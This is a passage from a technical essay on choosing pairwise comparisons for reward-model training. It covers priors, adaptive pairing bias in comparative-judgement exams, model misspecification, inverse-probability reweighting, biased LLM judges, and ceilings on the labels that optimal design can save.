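Adaptive designs repeat this step after every batch or every answer. Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, developed one for tournaments. Before each round, it finds the set of pairings with the largest expected information gain, and after the round it updates the prior with the results. They compared the method with random pairing and with a system that chess tournaments use.

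Random comparisons barely improve efficiency in the table, but they help a designer notice a mistake. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that an adaptively trained Bradley–Terry model converges on the true scores, assuming that every pair keeps receiving some fixed share of the comparisons in the long run. They ensure this by choosing a small fraction of pairs at random. No developer could keep comparing every pair in a pool of 100,000, but a random sample can still cover every direction in which the pool varies.

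### Priors that are too narrow

The convergence proof also requires a prior that doesn't rule out the truth. A prior can meet this requirement and still be so narrow that the budget allows too few labels to correct it.

The information in a prior can be measured in rater answers. At the guess (1, 0), one answer to pair 3 gives one unit of information about the length weight. A prior on that weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a precision of 100, so it counts as much as 100 such answers, all supporting a weight of zero. With a standard deviation of 10, the prior counts as much as a hundredth of an answer.

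Suppose the true length weight is 1.5 and the longer response wins 48 of 50 comparisons on pair 3. A designer whose prior standard deviation was 1 would estimate the weight at 1.43. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.31, and the model would predict that the longer response wins only 65% of the time.

The designer with the narrow prior probably wouldn't collect those 50 answers anyway. If the prior standard deviation for helpfulness is 1, the first 98 labels would go to pair 2, as they did when length was measured in thousands of words, and the designer couldn't detect the mistake from those labels.

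A prior that is too wide corrects itself much sooner, because even an unnecessary question produces an answer that narrows it. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 10 removes about one label's worth of prior information, so the designer asks for roughly one extra answer about length. With 4,096 features, though, one extra label for each direction adds up to 4,096 labels, so a developer on a small budget can't use such a wide prior in every direction. Wide priors also make extreme pairs look attractive, as pair 4 did under expected information gain.

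An overconfident ensemble has the same effect as a narrow prior. Suppose a developer trains five reward models from the same language model on the same labels, and none of the labelled pairs differ in length. Training leaves their length weights at the starting value, so all five predict a tie on pair 3. The developer sees the models agree, although none has learned anything about length.

If the models' length weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated information gain from pair 3 is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.333 bits under the wider prior. The developer would then mistake a valuable trade-off pair for a near-duplicate. Starting the models from deliberately different weights would keep the weights varied until labels narrow them. A few random comparisons would also expose the problem. Suppose the ensemble predicts even odds for six comparisons, but raters choose the longer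 response every time. The ensemble is probably wrong, since six coin tosses all match only 3% of the time.

### The first batch

Test designers call this shortage of early evidence the cold-start problem. In a computerised adaptive test, software estimates a student's ability after each answer and picks the next question to suit, usually the one with the most Fisher information at that estimate. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) quotes a claim that such tests can match an ordinary test with half as many questions or fewer. But after two or three answers, the ability estimate may be far off.

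Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying pointed this out in 1996 and proposed choosing early questions by how well they separate the current ability estimate from a range of other abilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The range narrows as answers accumulate, so the method gradually turns into the usual one.

The problem is worse for a reward model, which has thousands of weights instead of a single ability. Suppose the first batch has 500 comparisons, the model has 4,096 features, and no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others'. Then some θ fits every answer perfectly, even if the raters answered at random, and the estimated weights grow without bound unless there is a prior or some other penalty on large weights. A penalty prevents this, but it then largely determines the predicted win rates and therefore the factor p(1 − p) that the designer computes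 from them.

Designers have good reason to vary the first batch of comparisons and to be cautious with p(1 − p) in the second, since even Han and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the starting guess gets worse. Ranking software often shifts gradually from varied comparisons to close matches. One adaptive-pairing package on R-universe, a repository of statistical software, starts with comparisons that link distant parts of the ranking and moves to close matches later.

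### How early luck spreads

Adapting the comparisons to earlier answers introduces error, because chance affects the early answers and those answers decide what raters see next. Hamilton and Tawn explain how this happens in a league table. Two strong essays are paired because both have been winning, and whichever wins has its estimated score raised further for beating a strong opponent.

Suppose an essay wins three quarters of its comparisons. If its opponents are average, its estimated score will be 1.1 above average, since odds of three to one correspond to a gap of 1.1. The estimate rises to 2.1 if the opponents' own estimates are 1 above average. But if those opponents are really average and were just lucky in earlier comparisons, the extra point is an error carried over from their estimates. Weak essays get estimates that are too low in the same way, so the scores end up too spread out.

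A given set of comparisons and answers produces the same maximum-likelihood estimate whether the pairs were chosen adaptively or at random, but adaptive pairing makes misleading sets more likely. Hauser and Toubia's winner's curse is a similar effect in surveys that use numerical ratings.

Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments for each of several set-ups, with 100 items and 20 comparisons per item. When they paired items at random, all four penalties they tried kept the bias small. When they paired items with similar numbers of wins, every method stretched the scale, and only one penalty, which pulls the win rate of every possible pair towards 50%, recovered roughly the right spread.

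They also corrected the bias by simulation. They treated the estimated scores as true, kept the first round of pairings, and simulated the rest of the adaptive procedure 40 times. They then subtracted the simulated estimates' average overshoot from the original estimates. This reduced the bias almost to zero, but it requires the exact rule that chose the pairs. A developer who selects comparisons with their own software has that rule and should keep it.

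### The dispute over exam marking

Researchers in education have argued about this for a decade. In comparative judgement, examiners read two pieces of work and say which is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. The adaptive version pairs pieces with similar scores. Using this version, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a high reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

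That figure is meant to be the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the estimated scores).

Stretching the scale raises the variance of the scores, so reported reliability can go up without the scores becoming more accurate. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability values above 0.8 from random data.

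Alastair Pollitt, who devised the method, replied that Bramley's simulations didn't resemble real assessments. This is hard to evaluate because the spreads Pollitt considered realistic came from the disputed earlier adaptive studies. For *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) therefore collected real judgements of 150 English essays written for GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16.

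| | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 others | 34 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of estimated scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |

The combined data include a third exercise, in which judges from the adaptive group compared 20 of the essays with almost every other essay in the set. Vitello and Bramley used it to measure how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The adaptive exercise had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 after correction. The random exercise had a reliability of 0.70. (The final published figures were 0.84 and 0.72.)

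The stretching happened even though the adaptive exercise started with random pairs and moved gradually to close matches. After correction, adaptive pairing still looks more reliable than random pairing. But the scores from random pairing agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another essay by the same pupil. The two exercises also used different judges, so the study doesn't show which method ranks essays better.

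A stronger penalty would have removed much of the stretching. When Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the adaptive data, the standard deviation ranged from 4.60 with no penalty to 1.43 with the strongest version of their preferred penalty. With the combined data, the choice of penalty hardly mattered. Penalties act like priors, so results from adaptive data depend more on getting the prior right.

The company that ran the adaptive software also found inflated reliability. Kimbell, whose university helped to develop the method, reports that two teams of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The inflation was smaller in two mathematics studies, where reported reliability was around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

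Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who investigated for the company, recommended keeping matched items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart on the scale, up from 0.67. They also advised ignoring the reliability figure until each item had been compared 12 to 15 times. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was still worth having.

How much adaptive pairing can improve on random pairing depends on how widely the items' true scores vary. If their standard deviation is 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair gives on average about half as much information as an evenly matched pair. A pair 1.5 apart gives 60%, only a little more than a random pair, and a pair 2.5 apart gives 28%, which is less. If the standard deviation is 6.6, the value Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with expert judges, random pairs give only about 17%, so adaptive pairing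 can help much more.

Educational researchers are still proposing adaptive methods. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* uses the equivalence theorem to choose pairs. In simulations, it gave results similar to comparing every pair, with far fewer comparisons. Random pairing can also work without comparing every pair, using far fewer comparisons, so it would be the more informative baseline.

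A reward model's scores will probably be stretched less than those in a league table, where each item has its own separate score. The reward model uses one set of weights for all responses, so many comparisons contribute to each score and one lucky win matters less. If its scores were stretched as much as the adaptive essay scores, rewards would be about three times too large. This would have the same effect on training as cutting the penalty for drifting from the original model to a third of what the developer intended.

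## When the model of the rater is wrong

A wrong starting guess leads the designer to choose poor comparisons, but if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate will still converge to the true weights θ with enough labels. If the model is misspecified, no value of θ describes the raters, and the estimate converges to a compromise that depends on which comparisons the designer chose. More labels of the same kind only make the estimate of that compromise more precise.

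In a simple example, responses differ in one feature, thoroughness, which raters value only up to a point. The reward gap equals the feature difference x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, but the developer fits the usual linear reward, gap = slope · x. If all the labelled pairs have x at or below 1, the fitted slope converges to 1. But a designer who guesses a slope of 1 will put every label at x = 2.4, because the linear model implies that a gap of 2.4 gives the most information. The true gap there is 1, so the more thorough response wins 73% of the time and the fitted slope converges to 1/2.4, or 0.42. After 1,000 labels its standard error is 0.03, and there is no sign of the problem in the data.

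| Where the labels are | Fitted slope | Predicted win rate at x = 0.5 (true rate 62%) | Predicted win rate at x = 2.4 (true rate 73%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x up to 1 | 1.00 | 62% | 92% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2.4 | 0.60 | 57% | 81% |
| Half at 1, half at 2.4 | 0.51 | 56% | 77% |
| All at 2.4 | 0.42 | 55% | 73% |

Choosing comparisons adaptively makes this worse, because each batch moves farther from the differences that raters respond to. Once the estimated slope is 0.42, the most informative difference under the model is x = 5.8. A second batch of equal size there would lower the estimate to 0.21, and the next batch would go to x = 11, if the pool had such pairs.

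In general, if comparison i gets a share sᵢ of the labels and its true win rate is qᵢ, the fit converges to the θ that solves

Σ sᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 0,

where pᵢ is the win rate predicted at θ. When the model is right, the true θ makes every bracket zero, so the shares don't matter. When it is wrong, some brackets stay above or below zero and the shares decide how they balance.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses voting theory to study the same dependence. Its criterion is that a method's learned reward should hardly change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response to the data. A misspecified Bradley–Terry fit can fail this test because the copies change the shares.

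A D-optimal design can also hide the error. When there is only one weight to estimate, the design uses a single comparison, and some value of the weight will exactly fit whatever win rate raters produce on it. Fifty extra labels at x = 1 would probably reveal the error, because the model predicts a 60% win rate there and raters produce 73%, a difference of two standard errors.

### Bias and variance

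Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, asked where to take measurements when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. They split the average squared error over the region of interest into variance, which comes from noise in the measurements, and bias, which comes from the shape. In their simplest case, an experimenter fits a straight line between −1 and 1 when the truth is a quadratic. If the measurements are symmetric about zero, only their spread r matters, meaning their root-mean-square distance from zero. In units of the noise variance per measurement,

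variance = 1 + 1/(3r²),

bias = α²[(r² − 1/3)² + 4/45],

where α is the size of the curvature relative to the noise.

The variance keeps falling as the measurements move outward, so designs that ignore bias place them at the extremes of the region. The bias is smallest at r = 0.58, the spread of points scattered evenly over the region. The last two columns below, calculated from the formulas, give the increase in total error over the best design.

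| Error at the best design | Best spread | Increase from designing for bias alone | Increase from measuring only at −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance four times the bias | 0.72 | 12% | 51% |
| Variance equal to the bias | 0.62 | 2% | 226% |
| All bias | 0.58 | 0% | 500% |

Box and Draper concluded that, if an experimenter has to ignore either noise or bias, it may be better to ignore the noise. They also proved, for polynomials in general, that the bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of its powers and products) match those of a uniform distribution over the region, whatever the size of the neglected terms. Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, add that the fear of a wrong model should be modest, since nobody would fit a model they had ruled out.

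Taking more measurements averages out the noise but not the curvature, so α² is proportional to the number of measurements. Moving from the first row of the table to the second takes about six times as many measurements. A developer with a large label budget therefore has more reason to make the labelled comparisons resemble the ones the reward model will be used on.

The simplest way to do that is to sample prompts and responses at random from deployment. A random sample matches every moment on average, so the developer doesn't need to know which terms the model is missing. The same argument applies to yes-or-no answers. Logistic regression minimises the average log-loss on the labelled comparisons, so if those are sampled at random from deployment, the fit converges to the θ with the lowest log-loss there. If differences in thoroughness are spread evenly from 0 to 2.4 in deployment, that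 θ is the slope of 0.60, which predicts best overall even though it's wrong for almost every pair.

Random sampling still has two drawbacks. When a developer estimates 4,096 weights from 500 labels, the variance is so high that bias may be a minor part of the error. Responses sampled today may also differ from those in deployment, because training changes the policy that generates them.

### How raters depart from Bradley–Terry

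Proofs that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the true rewards assume that the data follow the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) instead starts from the comparison data and examines whether any set of rewards could have produced them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single reward determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and answers don't depend on who gives them. It states that these often fail but doesn't report how often.

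The best documented failure is disagreement between raters. Say half the raters give length a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. They then split evenly on Pair 3, whose responses differ by 2 units of length, even though each rater chooses the length they prefer 88% of the time. The fitted weight converges to zero, as it would for raters who don't notice length.

This distorts uncertainty sampling most. The predicted win rate of pair 3 stays at 50%, so the designer keeps choosing it. Expected information gain falls as the estimate becomes precise, so a designer using it moves on to other pairs. But information gain and the classical criteria wrongly treat answers from one person as independent. If ten raters from this population each judge ten comparisons like pair 3, the 100 answers measure the overall win rate only about as precisely as answers from 16 different people.

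Disagreement may also cancel the benefit of choosing questions carefully. In the crowd-label test by Zhou and Biyik, none of the five methods learned better from actively chosen questions than from random ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dumoulin and colleagues compared one rater who liked both short and long responses but not medium ones with two raters who each liked one extreme. Models trained on the two sets of preferences behaved very differently. Fitting a separate model for each rater captured everyone's preferences, but only in synthetic tests, and the method requires knowing how many raters there are.

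Missing features do more harm to criteria that favour large differences, such as D-optimality or information gain with a wide prior. Suppose raters care about accuracy and not length, but the reward model has no accuracy feature. If accuracy and length are unrelated in most pairs, the length weight comes out near zero. But suppose responses that are 2 units longer than the alternative also tend to be half a unit less accurate. If raters give accuracy a weight of 1, labels on those pairs alone would give length a weight of about −0.25.

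A model can also include a feature in the wrong form, as with thoroughness in the first example. In the simulated human–robot experiments of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10% of preferences. A Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships, kept improving with the same method of choosing questions.

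Sometimes the missing feature belongs to the comparison rather than to either competitor. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) uses home advantage in sport as its example. The order in which a rater sees two responses could have a similar effect, which is a good reason to randomise that order.

Intransitive choices mislead designers who leave out some pairings. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With equal labels on all three pairings, the fitted model gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for each pairing. A designer who has seen only the first two results would estimate a score gap of 1.39 between neighbours (A and B, B and C). When that gap exceeds 1.06, the D-optimal design compares only neighbours. The designer would therefore never test A against C, and would predict that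 A wins 94% of the time when it actually loses 80% of the time. How often people's judgements of language-model responses form such cycles is much less clear than how often people disagree.

Noise that grows with difficulty is most dangerous for information gain and D-optimality, because both favour trade-off pairs. It can distort the relative weights of features, even when the developer already knows one weight exactly. Suppose helpfulness and brevity each have a weight of 1, and clear wins have already established the helpfulness weight. If one response is 2 units more helpful but 1 unit less brief, the gap in total score is 1 and the more helpful response should win 73% of the time. If raters answer 30% of such questions at random, it wins 66% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.67. The developer then concludes that brevity has a weight of 1.33 instead of 1.

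Evidence on such errors is still indirect, like Hauser and Toubia's from rating surveys. A noise distribution that is wrong in the same way for every pair seems to matter less. In simulations for *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), when the noise wasn't logistic, the Bradley–Terry estimates of feature weights stayed unbiased, but the estimates of the competitors' own scores were biased.

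### Information gain under a wrong model

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested how much active learning bias arises when data are chosen by expected information gain. With this bias, a model trained on actively chosen data predicts worse, even in the long run, than the best version of the same model could.

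They first simulated 1,000 experiments in which the truth was a quadratic. When the fitted model included a quadratic term, information gain reduced the error faster than random sampling, and both ended at the same level. Adding an unnecessary cubic term did no lasting harm. But when they fitted a straight line, information gain ended up worse than random sampling. The bias grew with the degree of misspecification. In these models the answers don't affect which point has the highest information gain, so the designer would have chosen the same measurements however wrong the line was.

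Their second test is closer to rating responses. Simulated people chose between no change in their money and a gamble from a set of 200. The fitted model was expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome's value by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, the model learned faster with gambles selected by information gain than with random ones, and reached the same accuracy. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, the model predicted their choices less accurately with information gain than with random sampling.

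Assuming more noise than the data contain reduced the bias in both tests. Sloman and colleagues found almost the same improvement when they used the noisier model with the original measurements, so the benefit did not come from choosing different measurements. The drawback of assuming more noise is that the model gains less information from each answer.

This remedy needs adapting for a reward model. If the weights are free to grow, assuming noisier raters only makes the fitted weights larger and, apart from the influence of the prior, leaves the predictions unchanged. A developer could instead assume that raters answer some fixed share of questions at random, which keeps every predicted win rate below 100%.

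Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the prediction error into three parts. The first is the distance between the truth and the best available model, which no choice of labels can reduce. The second is the distance between the fitted model and that best model. The third measures whether those two errors add up or cancel, and is zero in ordinary linear regression.

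They also bound the total error. The bound multiplies the misspecification by the largest ratio of a comparison's frequency in deployment to its frequency among the labels. This ratio is infinite if the design omits any comparison that occurs in deployment, as an optimal design with few distinct pairs does. Reserving a tenth of the labels for random deployment comparisons would cap the ratio at 10.

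Tang and colleagues turn this into two criteria. The first reduces the information gain of points that make the labelled set unlike the data seen in deployment. The second also favours points where the fitted model disagrees with another model trained on the same data to differ from it. They tested both criteria on fitting a line to a quadratic, locating sound sources, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. The second gave the best predictions in all three.

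Even so, random sampling isn't always best. In the sound and drug experiments, the winning criterion chose the least representative data of any method. Choosing data that resembles deployment protects a designer who doesn't know where the model fails, but one who has some idea may be able to do better.

Other researchers change how they calculate the information gain. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss function less sensitive to a wrong model. Their method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game in which an opponent may distort the assumed model by a limited amount. The opponent concentrates the distortion where the expected information gain is highest,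 so a design that relies on a few questions that are informative only if the model is exactly right can't score well.

A designer may also want to find out whether the model is wrong. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a separate measure for experiments that distinguish one model from another. Similarly, among the designs with the smallest error, Box and Draper preferred those most likely to reveal a poor fit.

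### Reweighting and its limits

Adding random comparisons may not be enough to correct the fit. In the thoroughness example, replacing 10% of the labels at x = 2.4 with random ones from 0 to 2.4 moves the slope only from 0.417 to 0.423, because the other 90% still largely determine the fit. The developer can correct this by weighting each label in inverse proportion to the probability of choosing that comparison. The slope then converges to 0.60, as it would with random sampling.

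The correction can waste most of the budget. Suppose the pool has 1,000 pairs and all the designed labels go to one of them. After reweighting, the random labels carry almost all the weight, and 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 100 labels on pairs chosen at random.

Inverse probabilities need an adjustment when no pair gets more than one label, since each choice removes a pair from the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived the right weights. If the pool has N pairs and the budget is M, the mth label gets the weight

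1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the designer chose that pair from those remaining. If every remaining pair was equally likely, the weight is 1. With 1,000 pairs and 100 labels, the 50th label has a weight of 0.15 if its pair was ten times as likely as average, and 9.5 if it was a tenth as likely.

The method requires every pair in the pool to have some chance of selection. Greedy D-optimal selection breaks this rule because it always takes the pair with the highest score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest sampling pairs with probabilities based on their scores, or choosing uniformly at random some fraction of the time. They also show that the variance of the result depends on those probabilities and can be large if they are poorly chosen. The weights correct only for selection from the pool, so if the pool doesn't resemble deployment, the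 reweighted fit won't be right for deployment.

Removing the bias doesn't always improve the model. In linear regression, the weights brought the fit close to the one that labelling the whole pool would have given. But a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to classify images, did slightly worse with them. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes a network's errors look smaller on its training data than they are elsewhere. Active selection favours unusual, difficult examples, which makes errors look larger. Reweighting removed only this second bias, which had been partly offsetting the first.

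A reward model with 64 last-layer weights and several thousand labels resembles the linear regression, while one with 4,096 weights and 500 labels can fit any set of answers, so it is more like the neural network. The case for reweighting is clearer when a developer uses selected comparisons to measure a finished reward model's accuracy. Training is over, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset, and without reweighting the measured accuracy will usually be too low.

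### Biased AI judges

An AI judge is a rater with systematic errors, and at a cent or two per label developers have good reason to use one anyway. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study a developer who has some human labels and must choose which pairs to send to a judge. They assume that people follow Bradley–Terry with a gap of x·θ, and that the judge follows it with a gap of

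x·θ + w·a,

where w describes the differences to which the judge reacts in its own way and a says how strongly. Nobody wants to know a for its own sake, so statisticians call it a nuisance parameter, but the developer has to estimate it to recover θ.

Testing the judge against human labels in advance doesn't solve the problem, because its errors may cancel on one mix of comparisons and not on another. In an example from Du and colleagues with three types of comparison, the judge's errors cancel when the types make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data. If the design uses equal shares, the errors no longer cancel, and a developer who treats the judge's answers as human ones will get the wrong θ.

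Their solution is to count only the information that the judge's bias can't explain. Write A for the information about θ, D for the information about a, and C for the overlap between them. The effective information about θ is

A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

Suppose a judge puts more weight on length than people do, by an unknown amount. Its answer to pair 3 reflects the human weight plus this excess, and collecting more of its answers cannot separate the two. The pair appears to give 1.0 unit of information about length, but the overlap is also 1.0, so the effective information is zero. Ordinary D-optimality would assign half the judge's labels to this pair. An adjusted design would send the judge pair 2 and use human labels to estimate the weight on length.

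Du and colleagues' criterion, which they call nuisance-adjusted optimal design, also weights the remaining errors by their effect on the trained policy, much as Han and colleagues do. In a simulation with three types of comparison, its policy loss, scaled to account for the number of labels, was about 0.43, compared with 0.53 for random selection and 1.14 for the same criterion without the adjustment. Choosing comparisons without accounting for the judge's bias was therefore worse than choosing them at random. All three methods used the same final fit, which did account for the bias.

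Leaving the bias out of the fit as well increases the loss far more. The next table shows another of their simulations, with 3,840 judge labels and losses in the same units.

| Bias allowed for in the model | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 27.6 |
| The judge's real bias | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The real bias and one unnecessary term | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Any possible bias | 4.00 | 4.02 |

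The model that ignores the bias has the lowest predicted loss but the highest actual loss, about 70 times what it predicted. Including one unnecessary term in a model raises the loss by only 9%. But if a model allows for any possible bias, nothing can be learned from the judge's answers, because bias could explain all of them.

The developer also has to learn what w contains from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. Errors at this stage can reverse the ranking of designs. Du and colleagues simulated 960 human and 960 judge labels, and varied the number of earlier comparisons. With 240 earlier comparisons, the adjusted design lost 1.59 more than the unadjusted one, and with 480 it lost 0.77 more. The two were about equal at 960, and the adjusted design was clearly better only at 1,920, by 0.45. The adjustment directs labels towards pairs where bias and preference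 are expected to be easy to tell apart, so a poor description of the bias directs them to the wrong pairs.

They then tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They calculated the regret of the policy that each reward would produce, measured against a reward fitted to separate human labels. They didn't train any language models.

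| How the judge's comparisons were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, no adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |

The adjusted design had lower regret than D-optimality in 12 of 15 random splits of the data. D-optimality still achieved most of the improvement over random choice, and it selects pairs without using the policy or the judge's bias. Weighting by the policy without adjusting for bias did worse than D-optimality. With 1,024 judge labels and 256 or more human labels, D-optimality did slightly better than the adjusted design, but by less than the margin of error. The differences in accuracy were tiny, and the adjusted design's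 lead of 0.05 percentage points over random choice could easily be chance.

The setting also favoured the adjustment. Du and colleagues learned the features and the judges' biases from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which a developer starting from nothing would not have. They don't count these comparisons in the budgets. There are at least eight times as many of them as new judge labels, well beyond the point where the ranking reversed in their simulation. The human labels from the earlier comparisons also supplied the reward against which Du and colleagues measured regret.

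Entropy selection left the reward model worse than if it had received no new labels. Du and colleagues give no formula for the rule and say only that it favours pairs with "high predictive uncertainty". It probably chooses pairs with predicted win rates near 50%, but they don't specify whether it predicts the judge's answer or a person's, or whether it averages over plausible values of θ. If the rule did pick near ties, many may have been near-duplicates, which leave the weights poorly determined. Those weights could then swing widely, because the final fit had no penalty on large weights. The high regret from human labels alone, with as few as 32 of them, fits that explanation. A penalty might therefore have made entropy selection look less harmful without making its comparisons more informative.

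## What design theory predicts and what tests show

Design theory puts limits on how much careful selection can save and how many distinct pairs a design needs, and it predicts which pools leave room for improvement. A developer can check all three before buying labels, or compare them with published tests.

### A ceiling on savings

A developer who now chooses comparisons at random can calculate the most that a D-optimal design could save, without finding that design. Let M be the information matrix per label under random choice, and let L be the largest weighted variance, p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x, of any comparison in the pool. With k weights,

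D-efficiency of random choice ≥ k / L.

If L is 2k, choosing comparisons at random is at least 50% efficient, so the best design saves at most half the labels. The proof compares two kinds of average.

- Let M\* be the D-optimal design's information matrix. The trace of M⁻¹M\* is the average weighted variance over the pairs in that design, so it is at most L.
- The trace is also the sum of the k eigenvalues of M⁻¹M\*, none of which is negative. Their arithmetic mean is therefore at most L/k.
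- The product of the eigenvalues is det(M\*)/det(M). Their geometric mean is that ratio to the power 1/k, which is 1 divided by the D-efficiency of random choice.
- A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so 1 divided by the efficiency is at most L/k.

In the four-pair example, an even split over the pool has a largest weighted variance of 4.00. With two weights, the bound on its efficiency is 50%, and its true efficiency is 55%.

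The ceiling assumes that the plug-in guess is right and that every weight matters. A developer with a narrower goal may save more. For the policy-weighted criterion, trace(CM⁻¹), the efficiency of random choice is at least

trace(CM⁻¹) / largest p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹CM⁻¹x.

With the policy from the earlier example, the bound for an even split is 28% and the true efficiency is 43%. The best design would therefore save 57% of the labels, compared with 45% under D-optimality.

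### How many pairs a design needs

Atkinson and Woods's limit of k(k + 1)/2 distinct pairs comes from the size of the information matrix. The matrix is symmetric, so it has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, and each comparison's own matrix, p(1 − p)xxᵀ, is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A design's matrix is a weighted average of these points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them.

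The D-optimal matrix needs one point fewer because it lies on the boundary of the achievable region. If it lay inside, the designer could scale it up slightly without leaving the region, which would raise the determinant. With three equally good competitors and two weights, the design uses all three pairings, which is exactly the limit.

For a network with 64 last-layer weights, the limit is 2,080 pairs, so a developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could collect about five per pair. The limit means only that at least one optimal design uses no more pairs than this. Another equally good design may spread its labels over many similar pairs.

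Repeating a pair is as good as finding a new one only if the model of the rater is right. If the network lacks a feature that affects raters' answers, five raters who judge the same pair all respond to that feature, so their answers share the same error. Five different pairs might average out the error, for the same reason that Box and Draper's scattered measurements reduced bias.

### How the pool limits the gain

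Choosing comparisons well can save many labels when a few comparisons are far more informative than the rest. Suppose that the responses in half the pairs differ three times as much as in the other half, along the same mix of directions, and that all answers are about equally uncertain. A label on a wide pair then gives nine times as much information as a label on a narrow pair, while a label on a randomly chosen pair gives five times as much on average. Labeling only wide pairs therefore gives the same information with 44% fewer labels.

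If the pool has no such division and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, there is much less to gain. The weighted variances then follow a chi-squared distribution with mean k and standard deviation √(2k), so with many features they are nearly equal.

| Pool of 20,000 normally distributed comparisons | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|
| 64 features, repeated labels allowed | about 46% |
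| 64 features, 1,000 labels, one per pair | about 29% |
| 4,096 features, repeated labels allowed | about 8% |

The last row assumes many more labels than features. With fewer labels than features, a prior supplies the missing information, but selection would still improve little because 500 random comparisons in 4,096 dimensions would already point in nearly perpendicular directions. Real features are less regular and real pools contain near-duplicates, so the actual ceilings on improvement are probably higher.

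Drawing every response from one policy makes a pool more uniform. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, when one model writes all the responses, two answers to the same prompt differ less in reward on average than answers to different prompts. Theory therefore predicts small gains from selecting among one policy's responses and larger gains when the pool mixes models.

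### Choosing the largest predicted gap

The best-known selection rule for DPO picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, and is not an optimal design. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) draw a few thousand prompts at random, have the current policy write two responses to each, and get labels for the 128 pairs with the largest gap. A second version first keeps only the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy.

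In the four-pair example, this rule ranks the pairs 4, 2, 1, 3. The near-certain win comes first and the trade-off pair last, behind even the near-duplicate. A batch of the two top-ranked pairs gives no information about length. The rule also omits p(1 − p) and doesn't account for what earlier labels have covered.

Muldrew and colleagues hope to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. DPO's gradient weights each pair by the probability the model assigned to the losing response, so a confident prediction gets a large weight if it is wrong and a small one if it is right. Even if the model predicts 90% and is wrong 40% of the time, the average weight is 0.42, below the 0.5 of a predicted tie. The benefit more likely comes from the rest of the gradient, which grows with the difference between the two responses. A large predicted gap requires a large difference, so choosing pairs with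 a large predicted gap at least avoids near-duplicates.

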